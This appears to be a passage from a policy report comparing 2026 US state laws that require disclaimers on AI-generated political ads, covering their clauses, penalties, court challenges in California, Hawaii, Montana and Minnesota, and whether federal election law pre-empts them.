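| Ohio | HB 185, HB 362 and HB 1000 | Still pending in October 2026, with no vote in either chamber on record |
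| Pennsylvania | HB 811 | Passed the House in June 2025 and went no further |
| Texas | HB 366 | Passed the House in April 2025, failed in June |
| Virginia | SB 141 | Passed both chambers in early 2026 but failed in March |

In nine of these 12 states, at least one chamber had passed a bill since 2024, so the proposals had substantial support, and many died late in the process. In Alaska, lawmakers removed the deepfake provision from an elections bill, SB 64, before both chambers passed it.

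Some of these states may soon try again. A new Massachusetts bill with deepfake provisions appeared in October 2026. Higginbotham reports that the Kansas secretary of state's office, which testified for the 2024 bill, wants legislators to reconsider disclosure in January. So does Joe Nicola, a Republican state senator in Missouri whose label bills failed in 2025 and 2026. For now, the Kansas agency that reviews "paid for by" lines does not regulate whether political ads are truthful.

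### How the laws compare with where AI ads ran

The Wesleyan Media Project has not published a list of the 34 states where it found AI ads. If 27 states required labels, rather than the 30 Greenwood counted, at least 11 of the 34 had a label law and at least seven did not.

Higginbotham obtained the project's figures for Kansas and Missouri, neither of which required a label. The project found 10 AI ads in Kansas, with about $7 million behind them, and three in Missouri, with about $1.5 million. Together, they made up roughly 6 percent of both the ads and the spending on the national list. If all 13 ran without a label, they would account for about 8 percent of the roughly 160 unlabelled ads.

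One of the Kansas ads came from the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican-aligned group that has also run unlabelled deepfakes of Jon Ossoff, the Democratic senator from Georgia. Georgia has no label law either. The campaign of Adam Hamilton, the Democratic candidate for Senate in Kansas, told Axios that one of its ads on Meta's platforms also used AI, for the voice-over.

The Kansas and Missouri figures do not include how many of the 13 ads carried a disclaimer. Similar figures for the other 32 states, with a disclosure rate for each, would allow a useful comparison. A low rate in the states that required a label would suggest that many advertisers were ignoring the law or using AI in ways it does not cover.

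## What a label law covers, clause by clause

An AI ad with no disclaimer can break the law in Wisconsin but be lawful in Florida, even though both states have label laws. Wisconsin's law covers almost any AI-made audio or video in a political committee's ad. Florida's applies only if the AI content appears to show a real person doing something that did not happen, and its maker meant to injure a candidate or deceive voters about a ballot issue. Michigan, New Mexico and Colorado set other conditions.

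All five laws took effect in 2024, and Public Citizen's tracker still listed them in October 2026. The Wisconsin Legislature certified the text of its law as current on 1 July 2026. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*, from June, treats New Mexico's disclaimer law and Colorado's metadata rule as current. Hermani (2026), in *AI campaign ads are here. Is Michigan's new deepfake law ready?*, describes ads that tested Michigan's rules in July. The evidence for Florida is less direct. *Florida's Current Approach to Artificial Intelligence*, from Florida State University College of Law, reports that the 2026 session produced no general AI statute and that the state still relied on its existing laws.

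The table compares the main label law in each state. Michigan also has a separate law on deceptive deepfakes, which the table leaves out.

| Clause | Florida | Wisconsin | Michigan | New Mexico | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content that needs a label | AI content that seems to show a real person doing something that never happened | Audio or video substantially produced with generative AI | Any image, audio or video made wholly or substantially with AI | AI content showing a person's invented words or conduct, without that person's consent | Realistic AI content showing a candidate's invented words or conduct |
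| State of mind | Intent to injure a candidate, or to deceive about a ballot issue | None for the label, but the fine requires intent | None | None for the label, but the related crime requires intent | Knowledge or reckless disregard of the falsehood |
| Election window | None | None | None | None for the label; 90 days for the related crime | 60 days before a primary, 90 before a general election |
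| Who must label | The ad's sponsor | Political committees | Whoever creates, first publishes or first distributes a paid ad | The ad's sponsor | Anyone who distributes the content |
| Federal races | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Covered | Not mentioned | Covered |
| Satire and parody | No exemption | No exemption | Exempt | Label required, though the attorney general doubts this is valid | Exempt |
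| Notice in a video | Set wording, on screen throughout, plus 3 seconds of speech | Set wording, on screen during the AI portions | 4 seconds on screen and 3 seconds of speech | Set wording, readable or audible | Set wording, as large as the largest text, plus metadata |
| Who may complain or sue | Anyone may complain | Any voter may petition | Not stated in the section | The person shown, injured candidates and voter groups may sue | Anyone may complain; the candidate shown may sue |
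| Penalty | Misdemeanour, plus any civil penalty | Up to $1,000 per violation | Up to $250, then up to $1,000 per violation | Civil penalties; misdemeanour, then felony, for the related crime | At least 10% of the money spent on the ad |

### The content that needs a label

The Wisconsin Legislature's *2023 Wisconsin Act 123* (2024) applies to "synthetic media", meaning audio or video "substantially produced in whole or in part" with generative AI. This wording is unclear about minor uses of AI, because "substantially" suggests that a light touch-up doesn't count, while "in part" suggests that a little AI is enough. A video must carry the notice during each portion that contains synthetic media, so a single AI-made shot in an otherwise ordinary ad presumably counts. The law doesn't cover printed flyers, even those with AI-made photographs.

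The *Michigan Campaign Finance Act* requires a label on a paid ad that contains any still image, audio or video that AI generated entirely or substantially. In both Michigan and Wisconsin, the label requirement applies even if the content doesn't show a real person and couldn't fool anyone. For example, a video ad that shows a candidate's slogan over AI-generated farmland needs a label in both states.

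Florida, New Mexico and Colorado regulate false depictions of people. Under the Florida Legislature's *Use of artificial intelligence* (2024), AI footage of a city in flames needs no label unless it shows a real person doing something they didn't do. The statute refers to a false "action" and doesn't mention speech. Speaking to a camera is presumably an action, but a sponsor might dispute whether the law covers a radio ad with a cloned voice.

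New Mexico's definition has three parts, according to the state attorney general's opinion, *Does New Mexico's law requiring disclaimers on AI-generated political ads (HB 182)* (2025). The content must show a person doing or saying something they did not, AI must have produced at least some of it, and the person must not have consented to its publication. A candidate can therefore use an AI version of herself without a label.

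Colorado's *House Bill 24-1147* (Colorado General Assembly, 2024) has no exception for consent, so a candidate might need a label even on AI content that depicts herself. The law covers AI content that falsely appears authentic and shows someone saying or doing what they did not. It excludes minor edits that would not change what a reasonable person took from the content. Suppose a candidate runs realistic AI footage of herself filling sandbags during a flood, when she was at home. Colorado would require a label during its election window. Florida would not, because she isn't trying to injure another candidate. Brumfiel (2026) reports in *As campaign season gears up, AI-generated ads are everywhere* that candidates use AI to improve their own image as well as to attack opponents.

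The technology also matters in Colorado, where the law exempts content that depends mainly on a human being's ability to impersonate the candidate. A fake recording of the governor by a skilled mimic needs no AI label, but the same words in a cloned voice may need one, even if listeners can't tell the recordings apart.

### Intent and election windows

Florida's intent requirement is probably easy to meet for an ordinary attack ad, as long as "injure", which the section doesn't define, includes harming a candidate's chances. The section requires an intent to deceive only for ballot issues, not for candidates.

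Colorado's law applies only if the person distributing the deepfake knows that the candidate did not say or do what it shows, or recklessly disregards that possibility. A campaign that commissioned the fake would have trouble denying that it knew. Someone who reposted the video might have a better defence.

Colorado is the only one of the five states where the basic duty to label depends on the date. Its 90-day window for the election of 3 November 2026 opened on 5 August. The Colorado Department of State's *Deepfake Guidance Document* explains that the rule also covers deepfakes that began circulating earlier and continue into the window. A campaign that lawfully posted an unlabelled deepfake in July could therefore break the law by leaving it up once the window opened.

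New Mexico requires a disclaimer on deceptive AI ads at any time of year, and a sponsor who leaves it out may face a civil penalty. In the last 90 days before an election, it is also a crime for anyone to knowingly distribute such an ad without the disclaimer in order to change votes by misleading people, if the ad is reasonably likely to do so.

Michigan has a similar arrangement, but in two statutes. Besides the label rule for all paid AI ads, *Michigan Election Law* makes it a crime to distribute some deepfakes in the 90 days before an election. This applies only if the distributor knows the depiction is false and intends both to harm a candidate and to change votes by deceiving people. The content must also be reasonably likely to have both effects, and a reasonable viewer must be likely to believe the depiction.

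A disclaimer protects the distributor from that charge, but a sponsor whose label satisfies the campaign finance act could still be guilty of a crime under the election law. The campaign finance act requires only four seconds of text on screen, while the election law requires a notice throughout the whole video saying that the speech or conduct did not occur. If the deepfake alters an existing recording, the video must also direct viewers to the original.

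### Sponsors, stations and satire

A campaign cannot avoid these laws by having somebody else buy the airtime, but the rules for outside spenders vary. Wisconsin's law covers ads from candidates' committees, parties, political action committees and several other types of committee, according to an official analysis from the Wisconsin Legislature and *Wisconsin's New Regulation of AI and Deepfakes in Political Communications*. Neither source lists companies or individuals who buy ads directly. The statute has a separate sponsor disclaimer rule for those buyers, but the AI provision doesn't refer to it.

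Michigan's campaign finance act covers any person or organisation that creates a paid AI ad or first publishes or distributes it. Colorado's law also covers posts that nobody paid to promote. The Albuquerque Journal's *New AI disclosure rule in effect for primary election* describes an additional condition in New Mexico, apparently that the ad come from an association with more than $5,000 in contributions or independent spending. The attorney general's opinion does not include that condition in its definition of deceptive media, so it is unclear whether the law covers very small groups.

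Florida's criminal penalty applies to the person named in the sponsor disclaimer as having paid for, sponsored or approved the ad. Read literally, the penalty applies to nobody if an anonymous sponsor omits both the AI disclaimer and the "paid for by" line, although the sponsor would still have broken the older rule requiring that line. Florida has enforced the older rule against individuals. A Florida Senate analysis cites cases in which a committee officer was personally liable for a missing disclaimer and a consulting firm's president faced penalties along with the firm.

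Stations that air the ads are mostly not liable. Michigan and Colorado exempt broadcasters paid to run them, and Wisconsin exempts broadcasters and other carriers unless they are the committee responsible for the ad. Federal law usually prevents stations from refusing or editing a candidate's ad, so without an exemption they could be liable for ads they had to run. Florida's section has no such exemption, but it also has no penalty aimed at stations. Michigan also exempts news websites and periodicals if they have a written policy that advertisers must include the label.

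News programmes in Michigan and Colorado can show an unlabelled deepfake while reporting on it. In Michigan, the programme must make clear that the content is inaccurate, and in Colorado that there are questions about its authenticity.

Michigan and Colorado also exempt satire and parody, without defining either in their AI provisions. The exemption could decide many disputes over attack ads. Hermani describes Michigan ads featuring a fist fight between candidates and a possible tractor attack. Jackson (2026), in *AI regulations do little to change what people see*, asks whether AI campaign parodies of this sort are satire "or something darker". In Michigan, the sponsor of such an ad must label it if it doesn't qualify as satire or parody.

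Florida and Wisconsin have no satire exemption, although Wisconsin's ethics commission may create limited exceptions. New Mexico's law requires the label even on satire. The state attorney general concluded that the requirement is probably unconstitutional, because satire is unlikely to mislead a reasonable viewer. The opinion doesn't bind the courts, but the attorney general can bring criminal cases under the law, so a prosecution over an obvious joke seems unlikely.

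### Wording, size and metadata

Florida, Wisconsin, New Mexico and Colorado prescribe the notice's wording, while Michigan prescribes only what it must convey. Florida's notice must say that generative AI created the ad "in whole or in part". The text must stay on screen throughout a video and take up at least 4 percent of the picture's height, or about 43 of the 1,080 lines in a standard high-definition picture. Florida also requires a spoken notice of at least three seconds for "any audio component", so a normal television spot appears to need both a written and a spoken notice.

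Wisconsin has three versions of the disclaimer for video, depending on whether AI made the pictures, the sound or both. If AI made both, the text is "This content generated by AI". The disclaimer has to be on screen only while the AI content is. An audio ad must include a spoken notice at the beginning and the end.

Colorado's prescribed sentence states that the content "has been edited" and shows speech or conduct that "falsely appears to be authentic or truthful". It does not mention AI, so an ad could comply with Colorado's law without carrying an AI disclaimer. The Wesleyan coders may have listed a compliant ad as unlabelled, depending on how they treated the sentence.

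The disclaimer's type must be at least as large as the largest other text in the ad. Michigan's campaign finance act requires only that the letters be as large as most of the ad's other text. New Mexico's notice must state that AI manipulated or generated the content, but it only has to be readable or audible.

The small "AI Generated" tag on the Talarico deepfake would not have satisfied any of the five laws. Florida, Wisconsin, New Mexico and Colorado require different wording, and Michigan requires a spoken notice as well.

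Colorado also requires a disclosure in a deepfake's metadata, which is information stored inside a digital file, such as the date a phone took a photograph. The metadata must contain the disclosure sentence, the name of the tool that created the deepfake, and the date and time of creation. Where technically feasible, both the visible notice and the metadata must be permanent or hard for later users to remove. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* lists Washington as another state with a metadata rule.

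The metadata is of little use to television viewers, who never receive the file. It could help a platform, journalist or investigator who has the original file trace where it came from. A copy made by filming a screen would not preserve the metadata. Because the metadata is invisible, nobody can confirm that a Colorado ad fully complies just by watching it.

### One ad under five laws

Suppose a state senate candidate runs a realistic 30-second television ad in mid-October. In it, an AI version of her opponent promises to close the local hospital. He never said this and did not agree to the portrayal. Her committee pays for the ad, and she wants voters to believe it.

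The ad needs a label in all five states. Changing one fact at a time produces different answers.

| Version of the ad | Florida | Wisconsin | Michigan | New Mexico | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The only AI content is a handshake between invented people | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| It runs 100 days before the election | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
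| An outside group pays | Yes | Yes, if the group is a covered committee | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| The scene is plainly absurd | Probably | Yes | No, if it is satire or parody | Yes on paper, but enforcement is doubtful | No |

The candidate replaces the fake opponent with a two-second clip of strangers shaking hands, made with AI because that is cheaper than stock footage. Florida, New Mexico and Colorado require no label, since the clip does not falsely portray a real person. Wisconsin and Michigan require one because AI made the clip, even though it misleads nobody about the opponent. In Wisconsin the label can disappear after two seconds. In Michigan it must stay on screen for at least four seconds, and the ad must also include a spoken notice.

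**The date.** On 26 July, 100 days before the election, Colorado's primary was over and its general election window had not opened, so the original deepfake could run there without a label until 5 August. The other four states would still require a label. In New Mexico, running the ad without one that early would break the labeling rule but would not be the crime that applies only in the 90 days before an election.

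Michigan's criminal statute is less clear on this point, because it treats a primary as an election. The state held its primary on 4 August, so 26 July was within 90 days of the primary, though not of the general election in November. A prosecutor would still have to show that the sponsor meant to harm a candidate and change votes "in an election". The sponsor could reply that an attack on her November opponent had nothing to do with the primary. The campaign finance act would require a label whether or not that argument succeeded.

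Little changes if a political action committee pays for the ad instead of the candidate. In Wisconsin, it is uncertain whether the law covers the ad only if the buyer is a business or individual rather than one of the listed types of committee. In New Mexico, it is uncertain only if the buyer spends less than a set threshold.

In an absurd version of the ad, the opponent wears a spacesuit and promises to move the hospital to the moon. Colorado requires no label, whether or not the ad is satire, because the scene doesn't falsely appear authentic. Michigan's campaign finance act has no realism test, so the sponsor has to show that the ad is satire or parody, and an absurd scene might be neither. Wisconsin's rule applies as before. Florida's probably does too, because the ad still depicts a real man doing something he did not do and is still meant to hurt him, though the sponsor could argue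 that no scene this impossible "appears to depict" real conduct.

Two unlabelled ads can look identical and still be treated differently under the law. Sometimes the difference is the state or the date, which a researcher can look up. It can also be whether the person shown consented, whether the voice came from software or a mimic, or what the sponsor intended, and these may not be clear from the ad.

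Just over half of the ads on the Wesleyan project's October list did not show AI versions of real politicians, though some of those may have shown other real people. If the ads in Florida, New Mexico and Colorado resembled the national list, a large share of them probably fell outside those states' laws.

### Penalties and the cost of an ad

The fines in Wisconsin and Michigan are tiny for a large advertiser. In September, advertisers spent an average of about $550,000 on each unlabelled AI ad on the Wesleyan list. Michigan's maximum fine for a first violation of its label rule is $250, less than 0.05% of that sum. Wisconsin's maximum is $1,000, or about 0.2%, and it applies only to intentional violations.

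Complying with Michigan's law could cost a campaign more than the fine, so one that cared only about money would leave the notice out. The spoken notice must last at least three seconds, which is a tenth of a 30-second spot. If the airtime costs $550,000, a three-second notice uses $55,000 of it, or 220 times the maximum first fine of $250.

Colorado's minimum penalty is 10 percent of what the sponsor spent to promote the ad, or $55,000 in the same example. A hearing officer can raise the penalty to deter future violations. If nobody paid to promote the deepfake, the minimum is $100.

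Many ad purchases are much smaller than the average, and the fixed fines matter more for them. On a $5,000 online ad, Wisconsin's maximum fine would be 20 percent of the cost, Michigan's first fine would be 5 percent, and Colorado's minimum would be 10 percent, or $500. The fixed fines therefore weigh most heavily on local candidates, who have the least money, and hardly affect the groups that buy the most advertising.

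Michigan's fines could add up for repeat offenders, because each unlawful ad that a sponsor distributes or airs is a separate violation. This most naturally means one violation per ad, however often it runs. If a court counted every broadcast, 500 airings could bring fines of up to $499,250.

Criminal penalties are, in theory, a stronger threat. In Florida, omitting the label is a first-degree misdemeanour, punishable under the state's general sentencing law by up to a year in jail and a $1,000 fine. Michigan's deepfake law allows up to 90 days in jail for a first offence and up to five years for a repeat offence within five years of a conviction. In New Mexico, a first knowing and wilful violation of the 90-day rule is a misdemeanour and a second is a felony. But in all three states prosecutors have to prove intent or knowledge, which is much harder than showing that an ad had no label.

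Goldin reported in late September that state laws had not stopped AI ads from running without disclosure. Small fines and the many AI uses that the laws don't cover may be part of the reason.

A candidate targeted by a deepfake may care more about getting it taken down than about the eventual fine. In Florida, anyone can file a complaint with the state elections commission, which must provide for an expedited hearing. In Wisconsin, any voter can petition the ethics commission to bring a case. Colorado accepts complaints from anyone and also lets the candidate shown in a deepfake sue for damages or for an order to stop its distribution. The court must consider the suit as early as practical, and the candidate must prove the violation by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases.

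New Mexico lets the person depicted, an injured candidate or a group representing misled voters ask a court to stop the ad, but they cannot collect civil penalties or bring criminal charges themselves. Michigan's deepfake law gives similar people the right to sue but bars them from seeking a preliminary injunction, which would stop the ad while the case is pending. They can seek only a permanent injunction, which normally comes at the end of a lawsuit. If a deepfake first airs in late October, that will almost certainly be after the election.

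## What the courts have said about these laws

A sponsor accused of leaving out an AI disclaimer can argue that the state had no power to require one. By October 2026, federal judges had accepted versions of that argument in California, Hawaii and Montana, in cases about laws aimed at deceptive or damaging content. No court seems to have ruled on a law like Wisconsin's, which requires a short notice on AI ads whether or not they could mislead anyone. Sponsors in races for Congress could also argue that federal law displaces the state's rule.

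### Bans, labels and two legal tests

The First Amendment protects political speech more strongly than almost any other kind, and the protection extends to many lies. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against falsely claiming military honours. States can punish some false speech, such as defamation and fraud, but they usually have to prove that the speech caused someone a specific harm.

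Label laws allow deepfakes that a ban would prohibit, but they compel the speaker to add words, which can also violate the First Amendment. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a North Carolina rule that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors what share of past donations had reached charities, even though the figures were true.

Judges normally apply strict scrutiny to laws that single out speech for its content. Few laws survive this test, which requires the state to prove that the law serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would work.

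Courts often review election disclosure rules under exacting scrutiny, which is easier to satisfy than strict scrutiny. The government must show an important interest and a substantial relation between that interest and the disclosure. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down limits on corporate election spending but used this test to uphold federal sponsor disclaimers. Courts apply a still easier test to factual notices in commercial advertising, but political ads are not commercial speech.

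Judges could reasonably choose either strict or exacting scrutiny for an AI disclaimer. It is a short factual notice, like the "paid for by" line in a political ad, but it gives viewers a reason to doubt the ad itself instead of only identifying who paid for it. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for nine western states, has precedents for both. In 2023 it applied exacting scrutiny to a San Francisco rule that made campaign ads name a committee's major donors and, in some cases, the donors behind them. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), which concerned reports California required from social media companies, it held that even a pure transparency rule faces strict scrutiny if it compels non-commercial speech.

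California, Hawaii and Montana are in the Ninth Circuit, and the judges in the California and Hawaii cases followed the 2024 decision. Of the 27 states with label laws, 20 are outside the circuit, so its precedents don't bind judges there.

| Law | What it does | Latest ruling | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839 | Bans deceptive election content, with a label option for some speakers | Unconstitutional (August 2025) | State cannot enforce it against three plaintiffs |
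| California AB 2655 | Makes large platforms act on reported deepfakes | Displaced by federal law (August 2025) | Blocked; the state has appealed |
| California AB 2355 | Requires political committees to label AI ads | None known | In force |
| Hawaii Act 191 | Bans deceptive election media unless labelled | Unconstitutional (January 2026) | State cannot enforce it |
| Montana SB 25 | Requires a label on some AI content before elections | Probably unconstitutional (September 2026) | State cannot enforce it against two plaintiffs |
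| Minnesota HF 1370 | Bans deepfakes meant to influence elections | No decision on whether it is constitutional | In force |

### California's ban and the label on parody

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name "Mr Reagan", posted a mock campaign ad for Kamala Harris in which a clone of her voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls labelled the video as parody, but Governor Gavin Newsom denounced it and signed AB 2839 and AB 2655 that September. Kohls sued within minutes, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case page by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents him. The Babylon Bee, a satirical news site, and Kelly Chang Rickert, who also posts political humour, later joined the case.

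AB 2839 applied to realistic digital fakes that were reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or chances of winning, and to some fakes about voting and election officials. Anyone who received one could sue. Candidates could publish deceptive depictions of themselves with a disclaimer, and broadcasters and satirists had similar options. The law banned most other people from publishing these fakes.

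Judge John Mendez temporarily blocked California's AB 2839 in October 2024 and issued a final ruling against it in August 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California accepted in its *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025) that the state had a compelling interest in protecting elections. Mendez cited robocalls before the 2024 New Hampshire primary in which a fake Joe Biden urged people not to vote. But he held that California's remedy was too broad. The state could have relied on defamation and privacy law, limited the statute to lies about when and where to vote, or let only candidates who had been harmed sue. It could also have paid for public education or encouraged fact-checking.

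He found two further problems with the ban. It penalised fakes that might hurt a candidate but not flattering ones, so it favoured one viewpoint over another. It was also too vague, because the same video can help or hurt a candidate depending on who watches it. A fake clip of a candidate calling for open borders might please her supporters and alienate everybody else. At the hearing, the state's lawyer would not say whether the law covered the Harris parody that started the case.

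The ruling on labels is narrower. Satirists had to add a notice that the content "has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody", in type so large that it would often have filled the screen. Judge Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California wrote that a compulsory disclaimer on a parody "would kill the joke". He compared the requirement with a San Francisco health warning that would have covered 20 percent of each soft drink ad, which the Ninth Circuit had found too burdensome.

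This objection is stronger against large labels than against small ones, since Kohls had already labelled his video himself. California offered to give up the size requirement and keep the rest of the label rule. Mendez refused, because the rest would have applied to satire and candidates' depictions of themselves but not to more harmful fakes. He contrasted that remaining rule with "broadly requiring materially deceptive content to be labeled as a general matter". His remark doesn't rule out a general label law, but it doesn't endorse one either, and he would presumably have tested such a law under strict scrutiny too.

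California's label law for political committees, AB 2355, was not part of the case, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024). A committee that left the disclaimer off an AI ad in 2026 could not rely on the Kohls injunction. Even for AB 2839, the final order protects only Kohls, the Bee and Rickert from enforcement by state officials. Others can cite the court's reasoning but would have to persuade another judge to follow it.

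The state appealed in September 2025, and both sides had filed their main briefs by March 2026. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute listed no Ninth Circuit decision as of August. In describing its own brief, the institute discusses only AB 2655, the platform law, so the appeal may not involve the ruling on AB 2839.

### Hawaii's label requirement

The Hawaii case bears more directly on label laws. Act 191 banned people from recklessly distributing deceptive digital media about a candidate or ballot issue unless it carried a disclaimer. The ban applied from the first working day of February in each election year until the general election. A first offence was a petty misdemeanour.

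The Babylon Bee sued again, this time with Dawn O'Brien, a Hawaii resident with about 7,500 Facebook followers. She wanted to post AI images of Governor Josh Green holding signs with messages such as "Satire and parody require labels". Hawaii argued that neither plaintiff had reason to fear the law, because a reasonable viewer would not believe satire. The judge found that the law could apply, because people had mistaken the Bee's stories for real news and fact-checkers had examined them.

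On 30 January 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii barred the state from enforcing Act 191, three days before the law would have come back into effect. In the *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Shanlyn Park treated the disclaimer as compelled speech and applied strict scrutiny to the whole statute. *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026), a post on the Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, describes the result as a defeat for a disclaimer rule.

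Much of the case concerned whether Hawaii had alternatives to a ban. The state's expert, Alvarez, argued that realistic fakes spread too quickly for corrections to catch up. The plaintiffs' expert, Lucas, replied that written misinformation spreads the same way and that crowd-sourced fact-checking reduces engagement with it. The two largely agreed that teaching people to recognise deepfakes would help. Alvarez cautioned that this would take more resources than a ban, but Park held that a state cannot restrict speech to save effort. She also noted that Hawaii had offered no evidence that its existing laws on defamation and election fraud were inadequate.

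Some of Act 191's defects were specific to that law. It covered content made with any "digital technology", a term it did not define, and the state's lawyer conceded that it could apply to a private message seen by one person. It also made liability depend on "reckless disregard of the risk" of harming a candidate or changing votes, which Park found too vague. A law limited to paid ads by political committees, such as Wisconsin's, avoids these problems.

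Some other states' laws share features of Hawaii's Act 191. Act 191 required the disclaimer's text to be at least as large as any other text in a video, and Colorado has a similar rule. Act 191 also required the disclaimer to stay on screen throughout and, if the fake altered an existing recording, to direct viewers to the original, as Michigan's criminal deepfake law does. A sponsor in Colorado or Michigan could therefore borrow arguments from the Hawaii case, although both states exempt satire and Hawaii did not.

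The judges who ruled against the California and Hawaii laws objected to their lack of exemptions for satire, but also found them vague and too restrictive in general. A satire exemption alone might therefore not have saved either law, though Wiley's June 2026 alert attributes both defeats to the lack of one.

### Montana's ruling before the election

The Montana case produced a ruling seven weeks before the midterms. Dan Bartel, a former state legislator, ran a political committee called Accountability in State Government, which sent mailers with AI images of state candidates. One set showed candidates holding pride flags and wearing pronoun pins. Another criticised a candidate's support for a higher fuel tax by showing the candidate pumping ten-dollar bills out of a petrol pump. Candidates and their allies complained to the state, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Accountability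 in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen* (2026), and Bartel and the committee sued.

KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court* (2026) describes Montana's 2025 law as a ban on AI content meant to deceive voters in the 60 days before an election. MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026) describes it as a disclaimer requirement for negative political ads with AI content. Both descriptions can be accurate if a disclaimer makes otherwise forbidden content lawful, as it did in Hawaii.

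Just before the August hearing, the state's election regulator concluded that the mailers were satire and announced that he would dismiss all three complaints, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client's AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* (2026). The judge still ruled for Bartel in September.

The decision was narrower than headlines suggested. Lutey (2026), in *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*, reports that the state cannot stop the former legislator and his committee from using AI-generated ads in this election. O'Neil (2026), in *Judge rules against enforcing AI labeling in political mailer lawsuit*, likewise describes protection for those two plaintiffs. The law still formally applied to every other sponsor in Montana, but the state had little reason to expect to win against anyone who raised the same objection.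 Ambarian (2026), in *Judge restricts enforcement of Montana law against AI 'deepfakes' in campaign ads*, suggested that voters could see more AI in campaign ads as a result.

### Minnesota's ban

Minnesota bans knowingly distributing a deepfake, even a labeled one, if the person shown has not consented and the aim is to injure a candidate or influence an election. Courts have not yet decided whether the ban is constitutional, and the two challenges so far have failed for other reasons.

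Kohls and Mary Franson, a Republican state representative, sued Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, in September 2024 and asked for a preliminary injunction against the state's political deepfake ban. The Eighth Circuit upheld the lower court's refusal on 9 February 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). Franson had waited 16 months after the law passed to ask for the injunction, which the judges thought undercut her claim of urgency.

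Elon Musk's company X filed its own suit, *X Corp. v. Ellison*, in 2025. The judge put its constitutional claims on hold until the Kohls appeal ended but let it pursue an argument based on Section 230, the federal law that protects online platforms, according to *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025). That December she rejected the argument because X had not shown that Minnesota's deepfake law threatened it. The Minnesota law punishes people who spread deepfakes with the intent to affect an election, and X's lawyer admitted that it had no such intent, as MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* reports.

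Minnesota could therefore enforce its ban throughout the 2026 campaign. Other states can learn little about their own laws from the two decisions, because neither was based on the First Amendment.

### How the states defend their laws

Effective parody often imitates its target closely, which weakens states' argument that their laws are narrow because they cover only realistic fakes, not obvious jokes. California had argued that a voter could have mistaken Kohls's video for a real ad, which made it harder for the state to claim that its law left parody alone. Clear exemptions for satire, such as those in Michigan and Colorado, help, but the dispute then becomes what counts as satire.

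Harm to the person depicted is a better argument for laws that resemble defamation law. A fabricated confession can damage a candidate's reputation as badly as a false newspaper story. EPIC's *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2025) supported California by comparing AB 2839 with laws against impersonating officials and misusing someone's likeness, but it conceded that AB 2839 went further. Mendez and Park both objected that the statutes before them covered content that was only likely to cause harm, or only risked causing it, and let people who had suffered no harm sue. Colorado's right to sue comes closer to meeting their objections because the candidate shown in the deepfake is the only private individual who has it. The harm argument is weaker for the state's separate complaint process, which is open to anyone.

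The most useful precedent for label laws is the long-accepted sponsor disclaimer. Voters have seen "paid for by" lines for decades, and the Supreme Court has upheld them because they help people judge what they hear. California defended its satire label by comparing it to these disclaimers. Mendez rejected the comparison, partly because satirists work in a creative setting where any compelled words interfere with the expression.

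The comparison should work better for an ordinary campaign ad, which already carries a sponsor disclaimer and usually isn't a joke. A small notice with fixed wording takes up little of the ad, and if the rule depends only on whether AI made the content, officials don't have to guess whether the content might change votes. But such a rule also covers harmless material. Wisconsin would have to explain why voters need to know that a campaign used AI to make a picture of a wheat field. The answer would depend partly on whether labels help voters at all, and the experiments on that have had mixed results.

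### Whether states can regulate ads in federal races

Some of the best-known AI ads of 2026, including the Talarico deepfake, were about races for Congress. If federal law overrides state label laws in those races, the ads could lawfully omit a disclaimer even where state law required one. No court seems to have decided whether federal law overrides state AI disclaimer laws in congressional races.

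The argument for pre-emption begins with the Federal Election Campaign Act. Congress provided that the act and the FEC's rules "supersede and preempt" state law "with respect to election to Federal office". The act already requires sponsor disclaimers on federal campaign ads, so a state that also requires an AI disclaimer is arguably regulating the same thing.

The closest precedent is a New Hampshire law on "push polls", which are surveys designed to spread negative information about a candidate. The law required callers to disclose who was behind the poll. Like a label law, it put a state-mandated notice inside a federal campaign's message. In 2012 the FEC advised a polling firm that federal law displaced this requirement for its federal clients' surveys about federal candidates. Two years later the New Hampshire Supreme Court reached the same conclusion in a case against the campaign committee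 of Charles Bass, a congressman.

However, the push-poll notice identified the sponsor, which federal law regulates in detail. An AI disclaimer concerns how the ad was made, and no federal rule covers that. Under the FEC's regulation on pre-emption, federal law overrides state law on committee registration, financial reporting, and limits on contributions and spending, but leaves voter fraud and similar offences to the states. Some courts have also read the pre-emption clause narrowly. In *Karl Rove & Co. v. Thornburgh* (1994), for instance, the Fifth Circuit held that it did not displace state law on whether a Senate candidate was personally liable for his campaign's debts.

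The FEC's refusal to write an AI rule in 2024 helps the states somewhat, because it left no federal requirement for a state label to contradict. A sponsor can reply that the pre-emption clause applies even when state and federal rules don't conflict. The pre-emption defence looks reasonable against a law that only requires a federal candidate's committee to label its ads. It looks weaker against a law that punishes deliberate deception of voters, which resembles the fraud offences that the FEC leaves to the states.

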